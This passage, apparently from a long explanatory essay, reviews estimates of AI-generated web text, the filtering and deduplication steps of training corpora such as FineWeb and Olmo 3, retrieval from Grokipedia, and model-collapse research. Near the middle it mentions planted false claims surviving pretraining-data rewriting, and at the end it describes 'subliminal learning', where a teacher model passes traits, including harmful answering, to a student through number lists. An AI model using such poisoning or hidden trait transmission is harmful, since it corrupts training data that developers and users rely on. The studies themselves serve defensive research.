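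Bestvater and colleagues' main result looks much harder to reconcile. They found signs of AI on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. That is about a third of Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages a month later, although both teams used the same open Pangram detector. In Bestvater and colleagues' study, the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. They did not correct for AI pages the detector missed, but if it caught 72% of AI pages, the correction would raise the 10% only to about 13%.

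The rest of the gap probably comes from which pages and what text each team tested. Bestvater and colleagues included pages with very little text and ran the detector on the whole body of each page, including menus. They also chose a stricter setting for the detector, which may have missed more AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that if they had counted all English pages and not separated out the main text, the detector would have flagged 13% to 19%, which is much closer to 10% but still higher.

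The two studies agree more closely on new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the same share that Dolezal and colleagues found. In its account of the methods, Pew Research Center warns that only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and that these are not a random selection.

The share is lower in newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, tested 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector classed 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9% in total. The total was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. As on the wider web, the best-known publishers used AI text least. The share was 8% for articles in English and 31%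 for those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Russell and colleagues suggest that local bilingual papers rely more on automation, including translation.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles that were mainly AI-generated | January to March 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages with AI-generated or AI-assisted text | First half of 2025 | 35% |
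| Visokay and colleagues | Old and new pages in all languages, with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% |
| He and Govindan | Sites that were mostly machine-written | January to July 2026 | At least 21% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Old and new English pages of any length | July 2026 | 10% |
| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles | June to September 2025 | 9% |

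Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, which estimated that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. None of the results above is close to that figure.

Every study in the table except He and Govindan's used some version of Pangram. Pangram gave several of the teams free access, and some of Russell's co-authors work there. Several outside tests have found the commercial versions accurate, so this is not a reason to dismiss the results. But a blind spot in Pangram would affect nearly all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

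### What a detector can't show

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of three detectors available in June 2026. They caught at least 99% of passages that a model wrote from a simple request. When a model was first given five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% overall and 24% to 29% in scientific writing. An office does something similar when it gives a model its old policies and asks for a new one in the same style. Institutional drafts may therefore be harder to detect than ordinary web pages, though nobody has tested this.

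A flag also doesn't show how much the model contributed. Among essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model's help, the open Pangram detector flagged at least a quarter of those where the model contributed less than 25%. So some of the pages in the 24% may be human work with a few AI edits. Russell and colleagues warn that they can't tell what role AI played in the articles classed as mixed.

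Detectors don't measure whether a text is accurate, so researchers have to check the facts separately. The two teams that did so reached different results. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the articles classed as AI-generated, about eight times the rate for those classed as human. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 people check factual claims from web pages and found no significant link between a month's AI share and its rate of false claims. Each person checked claims from only five pages, or fewer than eight pages per month over 33 months, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The web also contained plenty of human error before 2022.

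A detector also can't show whether a person checked the text. If the housing manager looks up the regulation and changes "five" to "seven" in a policy of several pages, the detector's score will hardly move. The score would probably fall if she rewrote the whole policy in her own words, even without correcting the five-year period. Readers usually can't tell whether someone checked the text either. Russell and colleagues looked at 200 flagged newspaper articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

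## Routes from published text back into models

AI developers who collect web pages for training usually can't tell whether anyone has checked them for accuracy. Their filters remove spam, gibberish and repetition, but can let through a well-written policy with the wrong retention period.

AI companies publish little about their filters, so the best evidence comes from open projects. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains how one team turned Common Crawl into FineWeb, a public corpus of English web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the corpus for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and had 9.7 billion left after applying simple rules and removing duplicates. Judging by the overview in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), the usual steps have changed little.

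### Which pages crawlers collect

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites. They found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Obeying the file is voluntary, but the paper cites earlier tests in which both crawlers obeyed it.

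Reliable news outlets block AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones. Of the outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it rates low. Text from the highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% of FineWeb's 2020 data to 0.26% of its 2025 data. Some newspapers block most AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's under a licence, so their text may still appear in some training data. A town that wants residents to find its records policy has little reason to block AI crawlers.

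### Text extraction and simple rules

Software next extracts the main text of each page and discards menus and other surrounding elements. This step keeps the five-year period but could remove a correction the town had posted in a banner. FineWeb's language filter then keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English, so the policy would pass.

Other rules concern the form of the text. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if duplicated lines contain at least 10% of its characters, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These rules don't check accuracy, so a wrong policy written in full sentences would pass all three, while a correct retention schedule could easily fail because it is a list of lines such as "Complaint files: 7 years".

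### Quality scores

Many developers also use a classifier to score the quality of each page. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, a Llama model rated the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The team then trained a smaller model to predict these ratings, used it to score the rest of the corpus, and kept pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pages about business, finance and law became less common, so the classifier might well discard the housing office's policy because of its subject, whether or not the policy was correct.

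Style also affects the score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. All three classifiers they tested gave the new versions higher average scores, and between 5% and 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. Some of the rewritten pages may have been clearer and deserved their higher scores. But tidy writing raises a page's score just as much when its numbers are wrong, and AI drafts are usually tidy.

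Some classifiers may favour AI writing more directly. The developers of Olmo 3 included chatbot conversations among the examples of good text used to train theirs. *Gaperon* (2025) describes another classifier that was trained to distinguish synthetic instructions and popular Reddit explanations from ordinary web text. Its experiment showed that the choice of training examples can affect how highly a classifier ranks exam-style questions, but did not include policies or other institutional writing.

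Some developers also have a model rewrite pages before training on them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found that about two thirds of the false claims they planted survived this rewriting.

None of these steps removes a page because AI wrote it.

### Removing duplicates

Duplication affects whether a page stays in the training data more than accuracy does. Among the documents that passed Olmo 3's simple filtering rules, 67% were exact copies of others, and 23% of the remainder were near-copies. If 40 towns publish the same policy with only the name changed, deduplication will remove most of the copies.

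FineWeb finds near-copies by comparing the five-word sequences in each page. The software computes 112 short fingerprints from the sequences and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. Let *s* be the similarity of two pages, meaning the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. Each fingerprint matches with probability *s*, so the chance that the software treats the pages as duplicates is

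1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

Changing one word alters up to five sequences, so similarity falls quickly. The table shows the formula's results for two versions of a 1,000-word policy, with the changed words spread through the text.

| Words changed | Similarity | Chance of counting as duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 25 | 78% | 86% |
| 50 | 60% | 21% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.2% |

If an office rewords one word in 20, both versions will probably stay in the corpus. Suppose that 30 of the 40 towns change only the name and the other ten each ask a model to adapt the policy to their own style. The software would remove 29 of the 30 near-identical copies but probably keep all ten reworded ones, so 11 policies with the five-year period would remain. (Intermediate versions can reduce this number, because FineWeb also groups two pages together if both match a third.)

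Olmo 3's developers also removed repeated passages within documents, but only those of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words. A sentence that sets a retention period is normally much shorter.

Deduplication can remove a correction as well as a copy. The corrected policy differs from the old one by a single word, so the software treats them as duplicates. FineWeb keeps one page at random from each group of duplicates. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled page, which preserves the correction if the crawler visited the corrected page last. If it visited the neighbouring town's uncorrected copy a day later, the software would keep the five-year version instead.

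FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page can appear once for every crawl that includes it. If the town's policy was wrong for 20 crawls and has been right for five, the corpus could contain 20 wrong copies and five right ones. The team had tried removing duplicates across all 96 crawls, but in an early crawl this left pages of worse quality than those it had removed.

### Weighting what remains

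Developers then decide how often the model will train on each document. Some restore part of the influence of copying, because people tend to copy useful pages. For the open model *K2-V2* (2025), developers gave a weight of 10 to documents with more than 1,000 duplicates. In *FineWeb2*, a corpus for languages other than English, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) found that the most-copied documents were generally of lower quality. They grouped documents by number of copies and gave the most weight to the group from which the filters had removed the smallest share. Groups with an above-average removal rate, which often included pages that nobody had copied, got no extra weight.

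| Corpus | What remains of 40 near-identical copies |
|---|---|
| FineWeb | One for each crawl |
| Olmo 3 | One, which the developers may drop or repeat up to seven times, depending on topic and quality score |
| K2-V2 | One, with a weight of 5 |
| FineWeb2 | One, repeated up to 10 times |

Forty copies of a document count for much less than 40 separate documents, but sometimes for more than one. An error on a highly rated page can also gain weight even if nobody copies the page. In an example from *Olmo 3*, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times.

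### A test with nonsense pages

Some website owners resent AI crawlers and feed them endless pages of machine-generated nonsense to waste their time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, used such pages to test training filters. They ran nonsense pages archived by Common Crawl through their own reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline, and about 3.0% passed the filters.

About 8.7% of a sample of the raw crawl survived, but only 28.1% of that sample was in English. About 31% of the English pages must therefore have survived, ten times the rate for nonsense. The filters remove most of the nonsense. A reproduction of another pipeline, DCLM-baseline, did worse. It kept 5.9% of the nonsense and only 0.2% of the raw crawl, though that 0.2% was about four pages.

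Zhang and colleagues then searched the released FineWeb corpus. Two of its crawls had captured 36 of the nonsense pages, so at a survival rate of 3.0% they expected to find about one, and they found one. That page contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and the language filter had scored it 0.985 for English. The score was accurate because the words are English, and the filter doesn't test whether they make sense.

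The text in this experiment is machine-made nonsense, so the experiment tests the filters and doesn't measure how much faulty institutional text gets through. Only 0.3% of real technical documentation, which is closer to a policy, passed the reproduced FineWeb pipeline, compared with 55.3% under C4, an older set of filters. Filters can therefore reject useful text because of its format.

Zhang and colleagues also tested code deliberately filled with errors. A public pipeline for filtering code passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. In a sample they checked by hand, filtering lowered the share of faulty code files only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

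### Languages with few sources

In English, a faulty site is one among millions, but many other languages have far fewer sources. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 1,320 of them more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. More than 600 pairs have 100 documents or fewer.

Wikipedia also influences which other pages stay in FineWeb2. Penedo and colleagues used it to set some filter thresholds and to compile lists of common words that a genuine page should contain. For some languages, the reference text contained so much English that many of the listed words were English too.

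A few volunteers with translation software could fill a small Wikipedia in a language they barely speak. If a language has 100 documents and 50 are poor machine translations, a model trained on them would learn bad grammar or invented words from half of its corpus. Thresholds based on the same articles might then favour similar text. This is an inference from the make-up of the corpus, since Penedo and colleagues counted documents by kind of site but did not count machine translations. A developer who left out Wikipedia to avoid poor translations would often have little text left except the Bible.

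### Hired annotators

Developers also pay people to write and rate examples for training. Filters for crawled web text don't apply to this material, which developers value as human writing. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, to summarise research abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and an AI-text detector that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model.

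A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at about 30% when workers received no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but more alike. When the researchers asked workers not to use AI, the summaries left out more of the essential information.

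Both estimates date from 2023 and concern a task that suits language models unusually well, so they are a poor guide to how many annotators use AI today. Developers have also begun to use models openly for some of this work, as with the ratings for FineWeb-Edu. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people rate 100 pages by the same criteria, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot with rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

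### Private documents

Crawlers can't get behind a login, but private documents sometimes end up on public sites. Olmo 3's developers collected 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites, and used models to look for personal information and identify each document's type. They removed documents such as bank statements but kept conference papers that named the authors' employers, since such papers are written for publication. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that point. A records policy contains no personal information, so this check would not remove it.

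Chatbots are another possible route. An employee might paste an internal policy into a chatbot and ask for a shorter version. Whether the provider can train on that conversation depends on its terms and on the account's settings, which often differ between personal and business accounts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that public pages can take this route too, so a provider that trains on users' chats may learn from a page whose owner has blocked its training crawler.

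An office can also connect a model to its own files. The model then looks up the office's policy whenever someone asks for a related draft, and the five-year period carries over into the new draft even if the policy is never shared outside the office.

### Retrieval from AI-written pages

Retrieval is faster than training, bypasses the training filters, and reaches more of the web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 6.5% of the sites they checked blocked the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, while 10.6% blocked GPTBot, which collects training data.

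Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by AI, is a documented example. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025. Three months later, *The Guardian* asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. The subjects included salaries in an Iranian paramilitary force and the life of the British historian Richard Evans. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* reports that the model also cited it for claims about the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company.

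A citation doesn't mean that the cited claim was wrong, and a dozen or so questions can't show how often this happens. Grokipedia seems to be a minor source overall. Ahrefs, a marketing software company, found 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, or about 70 times as many, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). But the citations in *The Guardian*'s tests came on niche and sensitive subjects, as Rahul M (2026) notes in *Is Wikipedia's End Near?*. Niche subjects, such as the retention period for a town's complaint files, have few competing pages.

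Retrieval can also spread a correction quickly, because the next answer can use the new version of a page, but someone has to correct the page first. Grokipedia lets readers suggest changes for an AI to review, but the reviews stopped in April 2026. Masnick and Moody, in *grokipedia*, quote an investigation by the publication Lawfare, whose writers suggested adding that SpaceX went public in June. Other readers had already suggested it, some the day after the sale, and all the requests were still "in review".

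Монахова reports in a Russian news article, *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, that the reviews have since resumed. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) still found many errors in November but credited the site with finding details in obscure parts of the internet. During the months without reviews, any chatbot that retrieved a faulty article would have received the same error each time, no matter how many readers had reported it.

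## What training on model output does to errors and quirks

Retrieval copies from one page at a time, but training combines a whole corpus into a single set of weights. How often a trained model repeats the five-year period depends on how many other pages contradict it and on which drafts people keep before developers train the next model.

### Repeatedly fitting a normal distribution

Researchers often study training on model output with a very simple model, the normal distribution (the bell curve), whose only parameters are its mean and variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Each round of training has two steps.

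1. Draw *n* numbers at random from the current distribution.
2. Fit a new normal distribution to them by calculating their mean and variance.

On average, the new variance is (1 − 1/*n*) times the old one. It shrinks because the calculation measures distances from the numbers' own mean, which always lies in the middle of them, and not from the mean of the distribution they came from. After *t* rounds, the expected variance is

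original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ.

Suppose five towns keep complaint files for 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 years. The mean is 7, and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, so the variance is 4. If five new towns draw their periods from a distribution with this mean and variance, the variance of their periods will be 3.2 on average. If each later group of five draws from a distribution fitted to the group before it, the average variance falls to 2.56 in the second round and about 0.43 in the tenth. Eventually, all the towns in a group have practically the same period.

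That period may not be seven years. The mean also moves a little in each round, because five random numbers rarely average exactly seven. In this example, the moves add up to a typical error of two years, as large as the original standard deviation, so repeated fitting removes the disagreement between towns without bringing them closer to the right answer.

| Numbers drawn per round | Expected variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Rounds until it halves |
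|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | Almost none | 3 |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 693 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.99% | About 693,000 |

Statisticians can correct the shrinkage by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when they calculate the variance, but this doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still goes to zero in practically every run, although its expected value never changes. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If that factor were equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, one round of each would leave 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with a huge variance keep the average up.

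Using more data in each round slows the loss of variance but doesn't necessarily stop it. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds that if each round discards the old data, variance survives only when the amount of new data grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

Suresh and colleagues also analysed repeated sampling of words, which is closer to what a language model does. By their formula, a word that occurs once in the original data has about a 16% chance of remaining after ten rounds, while a word that occurs ten times has about an 82% chance. Rare facts, such as the retention period for a town's complaint files, are therefore the most likely to disappear.

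This kind of random loss doesn't favour errors. If it goes on long enough, only one option remains, and each option's chance of being the last one equals its original share. If 95 of 100 policies have the correct period and five have the wrong one, the error disappears 95% of the time and takes over the other 5%. An error spreads more reliably than this only if something selects for it.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

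Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which models lose rare content, from late collapse, in which the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

Their main language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 tokens to follow each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, used it to write another, and repeated this for several generations.

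By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of types of jackrabbit, according to Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*. The average decline was less dramatic. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, according to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). In a second version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original data in every round, and performance declined only slightly.

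The experiment probably overstates the risk to large commercial models. It used a tiny model, and the first version discarded all the human text after one round. The models also generated their datasets with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so reduces variety by itself. Shumailov told Science News that collapse is unlikely to affect ordinary users, because AI companies watch for changes in their data, but that people who build their own small models should be careful.

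Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens when developers keep the old data and add each model's output to it. Their mathematical analysis uses linear regression, which predicts a number from *d* inputs. Each round adds *T* examples, and random noise with variance σ² affects every answer. If each round replaces the old data, the error after *t* rounds is

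σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *t*.

If the data accumulate, the error is

σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The tenth batch of data makes up a tenth of the accumulated total, so its noise adds only a hundredth as much squared error as it would on its own.

| Rounds | Error if data are replaced | Error if data accumulate |
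|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

(The table counts the error after the first round as 1.)

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. The models trained on simple children's stories, then wrote an equally large set of stories for the next round. Their error rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. Adding stories also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a control that matched the size of the accumulated set but used only new stories in each round. Performance still declined, though more slowly.

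Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. The error grew slowly even when all the old data was kept, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. "Real" data is also a loose term in this research, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories.

Web archives accumulate data, so they are closer to the safer case, but accumulation also preserves old mistakes. An archive that keeps all the correct policies from before 2022 also keeps every crawl of the policy with the five-year period.

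### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. In some papers, the term means any increase in error compared with training on real data. In others, it means error that grows without limit, a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare data, or the appearance of content that the original data never contained.

Model collapse has so many definitions that two teams can look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model has collapsed. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw this as evidence that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

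Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely, since developers add data, improve its quality and keep older web data after training a model. They do expect models to lose some rare data, but say nobody knows how much or how fast. Several of them had worked on the papers about data accumulation, so they were partly defending their own results. Other researchers, including Dohmatob and colleagues, maintain that even a small fixed share of synthetic data limits how much a model can gain from a larger corpus.

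*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against judging collapse by averages over many runs, because a developer usually trains a large model only once. For example, when variance is estimated with the *n* − 1 correction, its average across runs stays stable, but it would almost certainly shrink in the one run a developer gets.

Later work adds new human data in each round, which earlier models often left out. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, fitted a normal distribution to a growing mixture of real and generated numbers without labelling which were real. The fit eventually reaches the true distribution as long as a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small.

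The error can take a very long time to shrink when most of each batch is generated. If less than half is generated, the squared error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, so halving it takes about twice as much data. Halving it takes four times as much data when 75% is generated, 32 times as much at 90%, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%.

The earlier estimates for new English web pages and articles, 35% and 50%, are close to the halfway point at which Turgeman and Tirer's results start to get much worse. But their generated numbers come from the latest version of a single model, whereas generated text on the web comes from many models, and people have often edited it. The threshold for language may therefore be quite different.

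Whether a model collapses also depends on the source of its synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided the other model learns only from stable sources.

### Training on synthetic text deliberately

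Developers now produce synthetic text on purpose, which would make little sense if any amount of it ruined a model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens that a small model made by rewriting web pages as tables, tutorials, maths problems, and lists of questions and answers.

To choose these formats, the researchers trained many models with 1.2 billion parameters and compared their average scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on an equal mixture of rewritten and original pages did better than models trained only on rewritten pages.

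| Format of the rewritten pages | Score with rewritten pages only | Score with half original pages |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The best curated web corpus in the comparison scored 13.77. Scores peaked when synthetic text made up 60% to 80% of the mixture. These results are compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's, because Niklaus and colleagues ran only one round and started from existing web pages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still describes keeping human data in the corpus as the standard protection against collapse.

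The experiments also show how a quirk can get into a corpus. A Qwen model followed the instructions for writing maths problems almost perfectly, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with the same text. A SmolLM2 model completed the solution in only 68% of its outputs, but its most common opening appeared three times. Training on SmolLM2's sloppier but more varied text gave better results. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to "template collapse", in which the outputs are so uniform that a model learns little from each additional one.

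Better benchmark scores don't mean the rewritten pages are accurate. A model that turns the housing office's policy into a table will probably keep the five-year period, since Graf and colleagues found that most false claims they planted survived rewriting.

*It's All Training* (2026), led by the AI company PleIAs, describes a corpus whose creators had more control over its sources. They based almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic questions, reasoning and answers mainly on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. In about a fifth of the examples, the right response is to refuse, correct the question or express doubt, because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to answer everything.

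A developer can correct 58,000 articles much more easily than a web crawl. But the process produces about 100 examples from every section it uses, so one mistake could appear about 100 times in different words. A filter for near-copies would probably not catch these repeats. Basing an answer on a source makes the answer easier to check, but doesn't show that the source is right.

Each team found that its own dataset did best. In *It's All Training*, models trained on the Wikipedia-based corpus beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on PDFs from the web by 11 to 17 percentage points. In Niklaus and colleagues' test, the same corpus (possibly an earlier version) scored 10.03, well below the best web corpus's 13.77. The tests used different benchmarks, comparison data and amounts of training, so it's too early to say that this kind of corpus can replace web text.

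### Approval as curation

Most of these studies feed back whatever the model produces. In an office, people choose which drafts to keep, and this selection is a form of curation. Let *w*(*x*) be the chance that an approver passes a draft with feature *x*, such as a particular phrase. If the next model learns only from approved drafts and reproduces them faithfully, the feature's new share is its old share times *w*(*x*), divided by the average pass rate. Repeating this gives

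share after *t* rounds ∝ original share × *w*(*x*)ᵗ,

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

A phrase can take over even if no approver strongly prefers it. For example, "robust framework" and an alternative phrasing start out equally common, and approvers pass the first 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time. After ten rounds, the ratio between them is (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2 to 1, so their shares are about 76% and 24%. After 50 rounds, "robust framework" has a 99.7% share.

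The same arithmetic can remove an error, even if most drafts contain it at first. Suppose 20% of a model's drafts give the correct figure, seven years, and the rest give five.

| What approvers do | Correct drafts passed | Wrong drafts passed | Correct share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a third of the errors | All | Two thirds | 94% |
| Catch 14% of the errors | All | 86% | 53% |
| Reject half of all drafts, right or wrong | 50% | 50% | 20% |
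| Favour the wrong version because it reads better | 80% | 90% | 7% |

The first two detection rates are roughly those of the physicians and the Claude Code testers described earlier. Even weak checking helps a lot if it happens in every round and the next model learns only from the results. Strictness alone doesn't help, because only the difference between the pass rates matters. When approvers judge drafts by how plausible they sound, curation makes the error more common than it would be without approval.

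Editing a draft can do more good than rejecting it, because selection can't supply an answer that no draft contains. If the correct period is seven years and every draft gives five, rejecting most of them still leaves only five-year policies, but a manager who changes "five" to "seven" adds the correct period to the data.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derived a very similar formula for image generators that offer several pictures and let the user keep one. Each picture has a reward *r*(*x*), and the user's chance of choosing it is proportional to *e*^*r*(*x*). With many pictures to choose from, this becomes the formula above with *w*(*x*) = *e*^*r*(*x*). They prove that the average reward rises towards the highest level the first model could reach, while the variation in rewards disappears.

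They also tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each round, their model generated 50,000 pictures, and a selection process that favoured high rewards kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was the probability that a picture showed an airplane, the model was generating almost only airplanes within ten rounds.

A second reward favoured pictures that an image classifier was confident about, whatever they showed. The ten classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. The equivalent in an office would be approvers who prefer clear, confidently worded drafts and have no opinion on retention periods. If drafts with the wrong period happen to be worded more confidently, the wrong period will spread.

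Adding real pictures in each round kept the classes roughly equal, and the reward still rose somewhat. For the two phrasings, if half of each round's training data is human text that uses them equally, the favoured one settles at about 53%. Real data offers less protection against people who select bad outputs on purpose. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to counter them.

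Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tested selection by correctness in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024). They trained models to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard algebra problem whose answers a computer can check, and to summarise news. Training on unselected output made the models worse at both tasks. Selecting the output with a verifier prevented the decline, even when the verifier made some mistakes. An office could similarly check retention periods by comparing each draft with the regulation, but many of the judgements in a policy have no reference answer to compare with.

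### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Averages don't show how a particular error gets into a model. The best-known such error is "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that sounds technical but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s that were printed in columns. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

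The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" turned up again in the English text of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them passages from the original articles to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced it, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also appeared in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

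| Step | Evidence | Shown or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning software created the phrase | The column break is visible in the scanned articles | Shown |
| A translation error created it again | The two Farsi words are almost identical | Inferred |
| Some models learned it | GPT-3 and later models completed passages with it | Shown |
| They learned it from Common Crawl | A comparison of what is known about the models' training data | Inferred |
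| Models put it into new papers | The phrase became more common in the 2020s | Inferred |

The last step matters most for the full cycle but has the weakest evidence. An author could have copied the phrase from an earlier paper or made the same translation error. The test also used passages from the articles where the phrase began, so it shows that the models had stored the phrase, but not how often they would use it when helping with a new paper.

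Still, this is one of the few errors that researchers have found in old documents, several generations of models and recent publications. They could find it because the phrase is nonsense and therefore as easy to recognise as a fabricated reference. Elsevier at first defended the term's use in one of its papers and later issued a correction.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is visible in the text, so a developer who knew about it could search for it. But in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait.

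1. They gave a model, called the teacher, an instruction to love owls.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers and kept only outputs that contained nothing but numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model, called the student, on these lists.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The researchers got similar results with other animals, and with computer code in place of numbers. In another test, the teacher was a model that gave harmful answers after training on insecure code. Its student also gave some harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from the training data.

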